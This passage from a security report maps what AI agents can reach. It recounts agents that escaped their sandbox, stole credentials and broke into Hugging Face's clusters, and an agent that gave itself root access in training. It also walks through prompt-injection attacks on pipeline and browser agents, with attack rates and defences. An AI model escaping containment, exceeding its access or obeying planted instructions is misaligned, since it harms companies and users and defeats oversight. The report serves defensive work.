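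According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), this outside sandbox had no direct network path to the company's cluster, a group of machines that run containers under common management. The agents instead got in through the company's system for processing datasets that users upload. Programs called workers open these files, and on July 11, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in the processing. One flaw exposed secrets stored on a worker, and another let the agents run commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

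The missing connection was from a stranger's dataset to the worker that opened it. It's easy to leave out because the worker appears to be the one acting when it fetches and reads a file. The agents sent later commands by the same kind of route, putting them in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. The workers fetched the commands and uploaded the results. A rule against incoming connections to the workers would not have stopped this.

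### From one worker to several clusters

Each worker held credentials and could get temporary ones from the cloud's metadata service. One stored credential led to a secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and that tool listed about 54 destinations. According to OpenAI, it took less than 13 hours to get from the first command on a single worker to administrator or host-level access in several clusters.

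Some access controls worked. An agent that tried to use one worker's temporary credential more widely could read details of its own machine but not the cluster's secrets. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys. But the agents could read one secret that contained 136 keys, so the refusals didn't stop them from spreading. Reviewing each worker separately could easily have missed the route from the worker to its credentials, from those to the management tool, and from the tool to the other clusters.

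The agents also created a new network path. One of the stolen credentials was for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which gives approved machines access to the company's internal network. The agents used it to enrol the outside sandbox on Modal, which previously had no path into that network, and then used the new connection to copy private code. A map that treats network paths as fixed would miss this route, so a credential that can enrol new machines needs an arrow to the whole network it gives access to.

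Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and OpenAI reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents did not tamper with the public models or datasets. The company fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters.

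### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it began requiring micro-VMs for all workloads in the research environment where the tests had run, and at first denied them all outbound network access. It blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed the proxy from that environment altogether. The longer-term plan goes further:

| Change | Connection it removes or guards |
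|---|---|
| No "direct or transitive" internet access for high-risk or untrusted workloads | Every chain of arrows from the sandbox to the internet |
| Sandboxes based on virtual machines | The agent's code to the host's kernel |
| One layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent one at the cluster | The sandbox to anything outside, even if one layer fails |
| Isolation, restriction or replacement of supporting services | The sandbox to a less protected server, and on from there |
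| Controls that stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries | The sandbox, or a compromised service, to the firewall's settings |

The word "transitive" is the most important part of the plan because it covers indirect routes, and the July sandboxes already complied with a rule against direct access. The last row is there because on July 19 the agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and created load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines.

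Two layers of network controls are useful if they fail for different reasons. An agent that takes over the machine around its sandbox might be able to switch off the first layer, but the second would still restrict it. The two layers wouldn't have closed the July route if both had allowed connections to the proxy and the proxy had kept its internet access. The micro-VMs address the kernel flaw that agents used on July 19, but they wouldn't have closed this route either, because a micro-VM can send a request to a proxy as easily as a container can. Removing the proxy did the most to close the route that led to Hugging Face.

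One exception to check is that high-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service where a specific workflow needs it, and other research workloads can get approval for live fetching. If the service returns only pages it has already stored, the agent's requests stop there. If it fetches pages live, it is a relay and needs an arrow to the internet. At OpenAI in May, agents with access to WebCache, a live service, found exposed Hugging Face credentials, created a repository on the site and set up a small relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

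### Unknown flaws and known connections

It would be unfair to expect OpenAI's engineers to have listed the flaws in Artifactory in advance. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls them previously unknown and describes how the company rushed out a fix. One could therefore object that no map would have prevented any of this.

But the map puts the public internet within the agent's reach even if the flaws are left out. OpenAI had deliberately connected the sandboxes to the proxy and given the proxy internet access so that it could download packages, and those two arrows are enough. On the bug-fixing map, which has the same arrows, the internet enters the set in round 3 of the calculation, regardless of how good the proxy's software is. By July there was also direct evidence, because agents had got online through the proxy on May 26 and an internal team at OpenAI had noticed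 disallowed internet access at about that time.

The events of early July show that fixing a flaw does not remove the connection it exposed. OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about, but agents were online again within about a day of the tests restarting. JFrog argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security. Fast repairs help, but while the connection remains, an agent needs only one undiscovered flaw to reach the internet.

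It makes more sense to assume the worst only about the servers that an agent can send requests to, and to treat each one as able to use all its own connections on the agent's behalf. Any server might have an unknown flaw, but assuming the worst about all of them would make the map useless. This approach is close to JFrog's advice to assume that agents will find and use "any accessible resource". The boundary then has to be on the far side of the server. For a package proxy, it could be a separate firewall that lets the proxy contact only named registries, so an agent that took over the proxy would still have to get past the firewall.

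A firewall like that would have blocked the bug-tracking site on July 8, unless the site was on the approved list. It might not have blocked everything, because registries often let the public upload files. OpenAI's agents stored files in an account at an outside service for software packages and container images, and the proxy fetched some of them. Such a service could easily be on the approved list.

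The map would also have shown OpenAI very little about Hugging Face, because an outsider couldn't have known about the workers' flaws or the secret with 136 keys. Hugging Face could have drawn the arrow from uploaded datasets to its workers and on to the credentials they held, but OpenAI could only have drawn the internet as one large box and assumed that an agent that reached it might get into some of the systems there. That assumption would still have been reason enough to cut the connection from the proxy to the internet.

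For the bug-fixing agent, the safest arrangement is a package store with no internet connection, which staff fill with approved packages. The agent would have to wait whenever it needed a package that wasn't there. Maria's company might find these delays unacceptable and keep the live proxy behind a firewall. The offline store would close the sandbox's route to the internet and the firewall would only narrow it, but with either one the agent could still get out through the browser.

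## Build pipelines and deployment environments

When the bug-fixing agent saves a fix to the repository, a build pipeline tests and releases it. The map shows this as two arrows, one from the source repository to the build runner and one from the runner to production. Each arrow covers several steps, and a boundary at any of them could stop a bad change.

Most recent research on pipelines concerns GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting site GitHub. A company describes its pipeline in workflow files kept in the repository with the code. Each workflow consists of jobs, and each job runs its steps in order on a machine called a runner. A step can run a command or call an "action", a reusable piece of automation, often from someone outside the company.

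### From the agent's branch to production

Suppose the agent saves its fix for the invoice page on a branch, a separate line of work that stays apart from the main code until someone merges it. The change then passes through these steps on its way to production:

| Step | What happens | Who can influence it | What can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A saved change, a new bug report or a schedule starts a workflow | Anyone who can cause the event, including the agent | A rule on who or what may start workflows |
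| Runner | A machine runs the workflow's commands on the branch's code | Whoever wrote the code, the tests, the workflow file or the actions | Limits on the runner's network access |
| Repository token | GitHub gives the job a temporary credential for the repository | Every step in the job, since each can use the token | The token's scope |
| Deployment gate | A job that names a protected environment, such as "production", waits for approval | The reviewers, and anyone who can edit the environment's settings | The environment's settings |
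| Identity token | GitHub gives the job a signed statement of where it comes from | Whoever chooses the job's branch, event and environment | GitHub, if the job has no permission to request one |
| Trust rule | The cloud provider compares the statement with a rule and issues temporary credentials for a cloud role | Administrators of the cloud account | The cloud provider, if the statement doesn't match |

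A workflow normally runs as written in the commit that triggered it. Anyone who could push commits to a repository could therefore edit the workflow file and run malicious code (GitHub, 2026). In June, GitHub released a public preview of rules that its servers check before a workflow run starts. In an earlier plan, GitHub (2026) gave the example of a company that lets only maintainers start its release workflows by hand.

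Such a rule would still let the bug-fixing agent start the tests, because the company wants every fix tested. The agent can then run its own commands by rewriting the test script that the workflow runs, without editing the workflow file. The map should therefore show that the agent can run any command on the runner that tests its branch.

### A compromised action

All steps in a job share its repository token, so each step has all of the token's permissions. *Granite* (2025), which describes a tool for giving each step its own permissions, uses the example of a three-step job that can write to pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). One step calls an outside action, `tj-actions/changed-files`, which doesn't need that permission but could use it to approve a pull request.

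*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed did not set the token's permissions. The study treats the default as write access to everything, but according to *Granite* the default depends on the repository, so anyone mapping access has to look it up for each one.

Attackers took over the GitHub action `tj-actions/changed-files` in March 2025, when more than 23,000 repositories used it. They changed its version tags to point to malicious code, so even workflows set to use a particular older version ran the new code. The code printed the pipelines' secrets in their build logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public. The attack lasted about 15 hours, until GitHub took the action offline. The attackers had probably got in with a token leaked through another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`.

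No AI agent was involved, but the missing arrow from the action's maintainers to every runner that uses the action, and from there to every secret in the job, would matter just as much on an agent's map. A workflow can guard against moved tags by specifying the action's commit identifier instead of a tag, because the identifier depends on the commit's contents.

### One trust rule in two versions

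Companies used to give their pipelines long-lived cloud keys. Now a pipeline job on GitHub can instead request an identity token from GitHub, using the OpenID Connect standard. In tests by the security company Datadog, these tokens lasted less than five minutes. The cloud provider verifies GitHub's signature, checks the token's intended audience, and compares its "subject", which describes the job, with the company's trust rule.

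Suppose Maria's company is called Acme and its repository is `acme/invoices`. Its first trust rule accepts any subject that starts with the repository's name. Its second accepts only jobs that name the production environment. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* gives the subject formats, which lead to these results:

| Job | Subject | `repo:acme/invoices:*` | `repo:acme/invoices:environment:production` |
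|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the agent's branch | `repo:acme/invoices:ref:refs/heads/agent-fix` | Accepted | Refused |
| Tests on a pull request | `repo:acme/invoices:pull_request` | Accepted | Refused |
| Job on the main branch, no environment | `repo:acme/invoices:ref:refs/heads/main` | Accepted | Refused |
| Job that names the production environment | `repo:acme/invoices:environment:production` | Accepted | Accepted |

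Under the first rule, a test job that can request an identity token can use the cloud role to change the live service. The agent controls what the test job runs, so it can reach production before anyone has merged or even read its code:

repository token → agent's branch → test job → cloud role → production

The second rule removes the arrow from the test job to the cloud role. But the subject of a job that names an environment doesn't include a branch. If the agent can edit the workflow file on its own branch, it can make the test job name the production environment, and the resulting token satisfies the second rule. Whether this works depends on the environment's settings. An environment without protection lets the job run, which restores the arrow. If the environment requires a reviewer, the route has two conditions:

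$$\text{cloud role} \leftarrow \text{job that names production} \wedge \text{reviewer's approval}$$

The agent can meet the first condition by itself, but it can't meet the second unless it can also approve the job, for example through a staff member's logged-in account. The company can also limit the environment to the main branch, so that GitHub refuses jobs from the agent's branch without waiting for a reviewer. GitHub lets a company include the path of a shared workflow file in the subject. The company can then limit the cloud role to jobs that use that file, and keep the file in a repository that the agent can't change.

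### How common over-broad rules are

Jones, in *AWS STS Finally Lets You Write Trust Policies That Actually Mean Something*, describes accepting everything from one repository as "the thing we all did". The available measurements cover related mistakes, so they don't show how many companies have a rule like Acme's first one.

Some rules have been far broader. For *No keys attached* (2023), Datadog Security Labs searched public workflow files and found more than 500 roles in over 275 Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. The researchers tried to use each role from an unrelated repository, and "a number" of the attempts succeeded. One role belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service. The rule's source file limited the role to the main branch of one repository, but it contained two settings with the same name, and the program that processed the file kept only the second. This removed the check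 on the subject, so any workflow on GitHub could read and change the service's private backup copies of its code. A mapmaker should therefore read the rule in the cloud account itself and test it with a token that it ought to reject.

Since June 2025, AWS has blocked new roles that are open to every repository, but older ones remain. The block wouldn't apply to Acme's first rule, because that rule names a repository.

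Rules can also remain in place after the repositories they name are gone. *Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) checked the GitHub owner names that cloud identities trusted, using customer data from the security company Astrix. It found that 14% of the names in AWS and 24% in Microsoft's Azure no longer belonged to anyone. A stranger could have registered one of these names, created a repository with the right title and received a matching token. GitHub (2026) has since added permanent ID numbers to the token's subject for repositories created after July 15, 2026. Someone who recreates an abandoned repository now gets a subject with new numbers, which doesn't match the old rule.

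A trust rule also does not restrict long-lived keys that are still in use. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 54% of organisations that use GitHub Actions with AWS rely only on short-lived identities, up from 45% a year earlier. The figure is 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Azure. If Acme tightens its rule but leaves an old cloud key in the pipeline's settings, the map still needs an arrow from every job that can read the key to everything the key gives access to.

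### Agents that run inside the pipeline

The bug-fixing agent works outside the pipeline and sends changes into it. Other agents run as a step in a workflow, for example to sort new bug reports or review pull requests. Strangers write much of what these agents read. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, studied how such text can turn into actions, and found two patterns:

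- **Prompt-to-agent:** The stranger's text enters the prompt of an agent with tools, and the agent uses those tools for the stranger.
- **Prompt-to-script:** The stranger's text affects a model's answer, and a later script acts on the answer. The model may have no tools at all.

A workflow in OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent Codex had both. One job put the title and text of each new issue (a bug report or request) into a prompt asking for suitable labels, and a second job applied whatever labels came back.

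To find such cases, Wang and colleagues wrote a program that draws a dependency graph of each workflow:

$$G_W = (V, E_{cf}, E_{df}, \alpha)$$

The nodes $V$ are pieces of data, such as an issue's title, and places where something runs. The arrows in $E_{cf}$ show what can run after what, and those in $E_{df}$ show where data can flow. The notes $\alpha$ record details such as which job a node belongs to. The program marks everything a stranger can write as tainted and follows the data arrows from there. For the Codex workflow, the chain is:

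issue text → prompt → model's answer → list of labels → command that edits the issue

Standard analysis tools stop tracing data at the prompt, because the model doesn't copy its input into its answer the way ordinary code copies a value. The new program assumes that a tainted prompt taints the whole answer. This assumption overstates the danger, but without it the program would have found only 103 of the 496 cases that the researchers confirmed. Finally, the program discards routes that strangers can't use because a check limits who may start the agent.

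The researchers ran the program on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It found a tainted route in 881 workflows and discarded 362 because of such checks, leaving 519 reports. The researchers reviewed each report by hand and judged 496 exploitable, 343 of which were previously unknown. They prioritized 187 of these and formally reported 85. The repositories behind the other 102 had no private reporting channel, so the researchers first asked the maintainers to provide one. By publication, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. The danger varies a lot. Some cases would let a stranger run commands, but in others, like the Codex workflow, the visible effect is a wrong label.

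Only 21 of the 1,033 actions in the study had explicit controls on who could start them. The most popular action did have them, though, and comparing the Wang and colleagues counts for four actions suggests that this matters:

| Action | Control on who can start it | Workflows that use it | Exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's `claude-code-action` | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's `codex-action` | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
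| Google's `run-gemini-cli` | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The controls are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because developers use these actions for different jobs. Among the 26 cases where maintainers replied, seven of the `ai-inference` files were called `summary.yml`, possibly because many developers copied the same template. `ai-inference` only sends text to a model and returns the answer, yet it accounts for 79% of the exploitable workflows. A map that covers only agents with tools would miss most of these workflows.

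Wang and colleagues suggest checking a model's answer against a fixed list before a script uses it, which works well for labels. They also suggest giving the agent only the issue number and having it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the text out of the original prompt, but the agent still reads it, so the arrow from the stranger to the agent should stay on the map.

### Attacks on live repositories

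*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks by running them in temporary GitHub repositories. Its program creates a repository, installs a real workflow, submits a pull request or issue with hidden instructions, checks what happened and then deletes the repository. The study tried 11 attacks on workflows for agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline), with five runs of each attack. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

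The most successful attacks used files such as `CLAUDE.md`, where a project's owners leave standing instructions for an agent. When a pull request adds or changes such a file, the workflow copies it to the runner with the rest of the proposed code. The agent's software then loads it as if it came from the owners. In one test, a pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that told the reviewer to ignore flaws of that type. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it when the instruction file was absent.

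Six of the nine models in the main comparison resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted both attacks through instruction files. Newer models may do better still, but five runs can't prove that an attack never works. By the researchers' calculation, an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate as high as 43.4%.

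Live tests also caught attacks that simulations missed. The standard action that copies code to the runner had also saved the repository token in a file there, and a simulated runner has no such file. AgentDojo wrongly predicted that 10 of the 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub would fail. SEAgent had stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test set, but that result is weak evidence of how well it would protect a pipeline.

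Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against nine of the attacks and counted how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still do.

| Defence | Attacks that worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't save the repository token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove instruction files and similar documents | 3 | 4 |
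| All three of these | 2 | 4 |
| Let the agent give advice but not merge code | 9 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Trusted authors only, plus the first three | 0 | 3 |

Every pipeline should avoid saving the token, since this takes a one-line change and had no downside in these tests. The zero for trusted authors is weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine attacks came from outsiders. Stopping the agent from merging code limits the damage but doesn't make its reviews reliable. If Acme counted an agent's review as the approval for a release, a stranger's instruction file could help get that release approved.

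### The cache that Cline's workflows shared

Cline makes an open-source coding agent and distributes it as a code editor extension and a command-line program. On December 21, 2025, the company added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the runner.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in an issue's title could make Claude run a stranger's code. It worked every time he tried it in a copy of the repository. The workflow's access looked limited. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, it ran on a temporary machine, with a repository token that could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code.

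Both jobs used the same cache, however. GitHub keeps a store of files, such as installed packages, so that later jobs can start faster. The sorting workflow ran on the repository's default branch and shared that branch's cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. A stranger who controlled the sorting job could replace the cached packages, and the nightly job would then run the replacements with Cline's publishing credentials at hand:

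stranger's issue → sorting agent → shared cache → nightly release job → publishing credentials → users' computers

A change GitHub made in November 2025 made Cline's route easier to use. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry, which might have blocked the route, but that month it started deleting old entries as soon as a cache grew too large. Khan explains that a job could then force out the genuine entries and replace them with its own within minutes.

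Production releases didn't use the cache, and Cline told Khan that they needed a maintainer's approval. But the registries where Cline published its software tied each credential to a publisher or a package, so the nightly credentials could also publish production versions. An attacker who held them could skip the production workflow and its approval step.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and got no answer. After he published it on February 9, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that carries the command-line program. Cline checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show the exposed one. The next day, someone anonymously told Khan that they held working credentials. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all of them.

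On February 17, someone used the npm token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was that it installed the open-source agent OpenClaw on users' computers. This version stayed up for about eight hours. Cline found no harmful code and no unauthorized versions of its editor extensions.

Nobody has shown that the attacker came in through the sorting agent. Khan considers it the most obvious route, and found failed nightly jobs from around the start of February that looked like signs of a tampered cache. Cline's own account confirms that the connection existed, through the shared cache and the credentials reachable through it.

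Cline has since removed the cache from its publishing workflows. It now publishes to npm with short-lived identities instead of stored tokens, and tests that a revoked credential no longer works.

### What each defence removes

Cline already used two common defences, a temporary runner and a token that couldn't change the code. These removed some connections, but not the one through the cache. The main options for Acme's pipeline compare as follows.

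| Defence | Connection it removes | What can still get through | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runners for agents and releases | Agent's job to the release job, through a shared machine | Caches and credentials that both jobs use | Little |
| No cache in release jobs | Earlier jobs to the release job, through stored files | Harmful code already in the repository or its packages | A few minutes per release |
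| Read-only repository token | Job to the source repository | Any other credential in the job | None, unless the job has to save changes |
| Protected environment limited to the main branch, with a matching trust rule | Agent's branch to the cloud role | Anything that someone merges into the main branch | None |
| Human approval of each release | Main branch to production without a person's consent | Whatever the reviewer misses | Until the reviewer answers |
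| Human approval before an agent reads a stranger's text | Stranger to agent without a person's consent | Text that the person lets through | Until someone answers, for every issue or pull request |

The first four measures take so little effort that Acme should use them all, although the bug-fixing agent itself needs a token that can save changes. Acme should let that token write only to the agent's own branches. If the agent can merge its fixes into the main branch, limiting the deployment environment to that branch adds no protection.

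Human approval is the most burdensome safeguard. Isbarov and colleagues point out that a person can stop every attack they tested by withholding approval, but that granting it restores the exposure. Requiring approval for every bug report before the agent sees it would remove most of the reason for having the agent. It makes more sense for Acme to require one approval per release, from a colleague whose account the agent can't use, after the tests have finished and the full change can be read.

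Manual approval would still be awkward for a nightly release like Cline's, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. Khan suggests publishing test versions under a separate name, with credentials that work only for that name. An attacker who stole those credentials could still harm people who install test versions, but couldn't publish to everyone else, and the nightly releases wouldn't need anyone to approve them.

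## Browsers that carry logged-in sessions

The browser on the bug-fixing map has one arrow, which leads to a box marked "logged-in accounts". That box probably represents more accounts than Maria could list from memory.

### How a website recognizes Maria

When Maria logs in to a website, the site checks her password and sends her browser a session cookie, a long random string linked to her account. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to every later request to that site. The site looks up the string and treats each request as Maria's until she logs out or the session expires. Sessions can last from minutes to months.

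A session cookie is a credential, and usually a broad one. The repository token allows changes to one repository, but a session cookie allows almost anything Maria can do on the site.

The browser keeps its cookies, saved passwords and history in a profile. An agent that works in Maria's profile can use her cookies without seeing them. When it clicks a link, the browser attaches the right cookie, and the site receives the same request it would have received from Maria.

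Companies sell access to logged-in sessions as a feature. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser extension that reads pages, clicks and types "using your existing logins". The company offers it for internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals that don't otherwise connect to Claude. These systems often have no token with limited permissions, so the agent gets either all of the user's access or none.

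### One login, many services

Many companies use single sign-on, where staff log in once to a central login service that vouches for them at other sites. Suppose Maria opens the expenses site for the first time in months:

1. The expenses site finds no session cookie of its own and sends her browser to the login service.
2. The browser attaches the login service's cookie, so the login service recognizes her.
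3. The login service sends the browser back with a signed statement that this is Maria.
4. The expenses site checks the signature and issues its own session cookie.

Maria can log in without typing her credentials, and so could an agent using her browser profile. Counting her open tabs, or even her current cookies, would therefore miss most of what the agent can open.

Say Acme's login service covers 40 applications and Maria has 6 of them open. If the map replaces the single box with the login service and each application, the agent's reach rises from 11 parts to 51. One of the 40 applications, the site for managing the live service, has the arrow to production. If Maria's personal email is open in the same profile, the map must also include every account whose password she could reset through that email.

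Logging out of one application does little, because the login service can sign the user straight back in. A better control is for the login service to require a fresh second factor, such as a tap on a hardware key, before it opens the most sensitive applications.

### Reading one site and acting on another

Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is a page's protocol, host name and port, so `https://mail.example.com` and `https://bugs.example.com` are different origins. A script on the bug site can make the browser send a request to the mail site, but it can't read the reply unless the mail site allows it. Without this rule, a script on any page Maria visited could read her email.

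The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the person at the keyboard, who can copy a paragraph from one tab and paste it into another. An agent can likewise read a page on one site, keep the text in its context, and type it into a form on another. No script crosses between origins, so the browser has nothing to block. Unlike that person, the agent may treat text on the first page as instructions and change what it does.

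The map needs a route through the agent from every site it can read to every site where it can act. For the 40 applications and one public bug tracker, that makes 41 × 40 = 1,640 possible flows from one site to another. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) compares an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control to a bypass of Site Isolation, Chrome's separation between websites.

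Google gives each task two lists of origins, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. If the agent can only read two sites but can read and act on a third, data can flow between sites only from each of the first two to the third. The browser enforces the lists by not showing the agent content from any other origin. Parker explains, however, that the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

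### What the Comet attack crossed

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), in which Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. They work for Brave, which was building a competing agent. In their test, a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page where a comment contained hidden instructions. Following those instructions, Comet's agent looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's site, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail account, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could have taken over the user's Perplexity account.

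stranger's comment → agent → open mailbox → one-time code → Perplexity account

The one-time code was supposed to prove that whoever logged in could read the user's email. The agent could read that email too, so the code gave no protection. Such a code can stop an agent only if it is sent somewhere the agent can't read.

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but it was incomplete. A second fix seemed to work on August 13. Chaikin and Sahib published their findings on August 20, then discovered that the problem still wasn't fully fixed.

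### How often attacks succeed now

Attacks on browser agents have become much less likely to succeed. When Anthropic piloted its Chrome extension in August 2025, 23.6% of attacks across 123 test cases succeeded without added safeguards (quoted in Willison, 2025). The table shows the company's later tests.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025: automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
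| Chrome extension's general release: attacks by professional testers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| The same test | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026: 110 environments, 10 attempts each | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| The same test | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| The same test | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
| The same test | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that an attack's success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the defence, though the two tests also differ in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks on that model succeeded with its improved safeguards in place. When professional testers wrote stronger attacks, 16.7% got past the best safeguards from that month.

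The zeros for September need the same caution. Anthropic developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then ran them on the newer ones, so the attackers could not adjust to the latest safeguards. Even if the 110 environments were a fair sample, a result of zero would be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 3% of similar environments. Still, the few attacks that did succeed were all in scenarios that Anthropic judged low severity.

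A related test, in which the agent operates a computer through its screen, provides stronger evidence. The attacker trained on the same 14 scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, which had no safeguards designed for prompt injection.

An agent's box on the map should list every model that may run it, because a session can move from one model to another. When a filter flags a request as possibly involving hacking or biology, it can pass the session from Fable 5.1 to an older model. In the September browser test, Claude Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, or about 121, and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Fable 5.1 handled about 924 attempts itself, and 8 of those attacks succeeded. The sessions that changed models weren't a random sample, so these numbers don't give a fair comparison of the two models.

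Other companies' models seem to be less resistant to attack. Gray Swan built a test with AISI, its US counterpart and model developers, using 1,804 attacks from public competitions. It covers coding, tools and control of a computer screen, which is the closest of the three to browsing. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall against Fable 5.1, and 4.1% of the time on the screen tasks. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% overall, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a newer model that Anthropic has since released, so these figures are no longer the latest.

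*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to find attacks on Atlas, its own browser, but gives no attack rate. In one attack, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the CEO. OpenAI then trained Atlas's agent against these attacks.

### Which defences are boundaries

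Most of the progress in these tests comes from defences that rely on a model's judgment. Anthropic's and Google's defences compare as follows.

| Defence | What makes the decision | Boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Training against planted instructions | The agent's model | No |
| Scanning pages for planted instructions | A trained classifier | No |
| Reviewing each action before it runs | A second model | No |
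| Asking the user before a purchase or message | The agent, then the user | No |
| Asking the user before opening a bank or medical site | A fixed list, then the user | Only until the user agrees |
| Limiting a task to relevant sites | A model picks the sites, and the browser enforces the list | Only as good as the list |
| Refusing addresses written by the model unless they are known public ones | A fixed check | Yes |
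| Limiting the agent to approved domains | A list set by an administrator | Yes |

The reviewing model is the hardest to classify, because it can stop an action the agent proposes. Parker describes Google's version, which receives only a summary of the proposed action and never the web page, so a stranger's text can't reach it directly. That makes it much harder to manipulate, but it could still misjudge whether the action fits the user's request.

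Chrome also keeps saved passwords away from the agent and asks the user before using one to log in. This protects only accounts that are logged out, because the browser doesn't need a password to use an account that is already logged in.

An approved-domain list can also leave the agent with broad access. If Acme puts its code-hosting site on the list, the agent can do anything there that Maria's account can, including approving a release.

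### Four ways to give an agent a browser

A company can avoid many of these questions by choosing which sessions the browser holds in the first place.

| Browser | Accounts the agent reaches | What a password or second factor still protects | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's own profile | Every open account, and everything the login service opens | Logged-out accounts, and actions that need fresh proof | Nothing |
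| A separate, empty profile | Only accounts that someone logs in to there | All other accounts | Saved logins, and some time for setup |
| A remote browser on another company's servers | Only accounts that someone logs in to there | All other accounts | Usually access to internal sites |
| Logged-out browsing | None | All accounts | Every task that needs an account |

The protection in the first row works only if the agent can't supply the proof itself. A hardware key that Maria has to touch meets this condition, but a code sent to her open mailbox doesn't. Weak passwords are a risk in every row. Anthropic found that some of its training environments had accidentally rewarded Fable 5.1 for guessing credentials, and that the behavior had spread to other computer tasks. The company removed those environments from later training runs.

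An agent given an empty browser profile may still have access through other routes. On some company computers, the operating system logs staff in to internal sites whichever profile they use. Some internal sites are also open to anyone on the office network. And if the agent can run commands under Maria's account on the same laptop, it may be able to open the files of her usual profile. A mapmaker should try a few internal addresses in the new profile before drawing it without arrows.

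A remote browser avoids those problems because it runs on a different machine, but its operator then holds the sessions, much as Drift held its customers' tokens. The map should therefore include the operator. An agent may also find a remote browser by itself. During the July break-in, one of OpenAI's agents used an exposed token to get a public screenshot service to fetch data from Hugging Face, then read cloud storage credentials from the resulting screenshot. A safe profile for the agent's official browser would have made no difference.

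Atlas has a logged-out mode that uses none of the user's existing cookies and logs in to accounts only with specific approval. OpenAI recommends it whenever a task doesn't need an account. Willison quotes the company's security chief describing logged-in mode as best suited to "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", a category that doesn't include pages where strangers post bug reports.

The bug-fixing agent could read public reports while logged out. If it also has to reply to them, Acme could give it a separate profile with its own account on the bug tracker and no session at the login service. The agent could then reach 11 parts instead of 51. Those 11 would still include production, but the agent could reach it only through the build pipeline, subject to any approval Acme requires there.

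### A browser with full system rights

Websites use cookies to identify the browser's logged-in user. On the computer, the browser runs under a local account, whose permissions determine which files and programs the browser can change.

OpenAI found an example of this when it reviewed the training of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. A training task told an agent to post on a locally run social media site and make the post show a particular update time. The site had no feature for setting the time, so the agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser was running with root privileges, which give unrestricted control of the system. It used the browser to overwrite the settings that determine who can act as an administrator, gave itself root access, and changed the time on the post.

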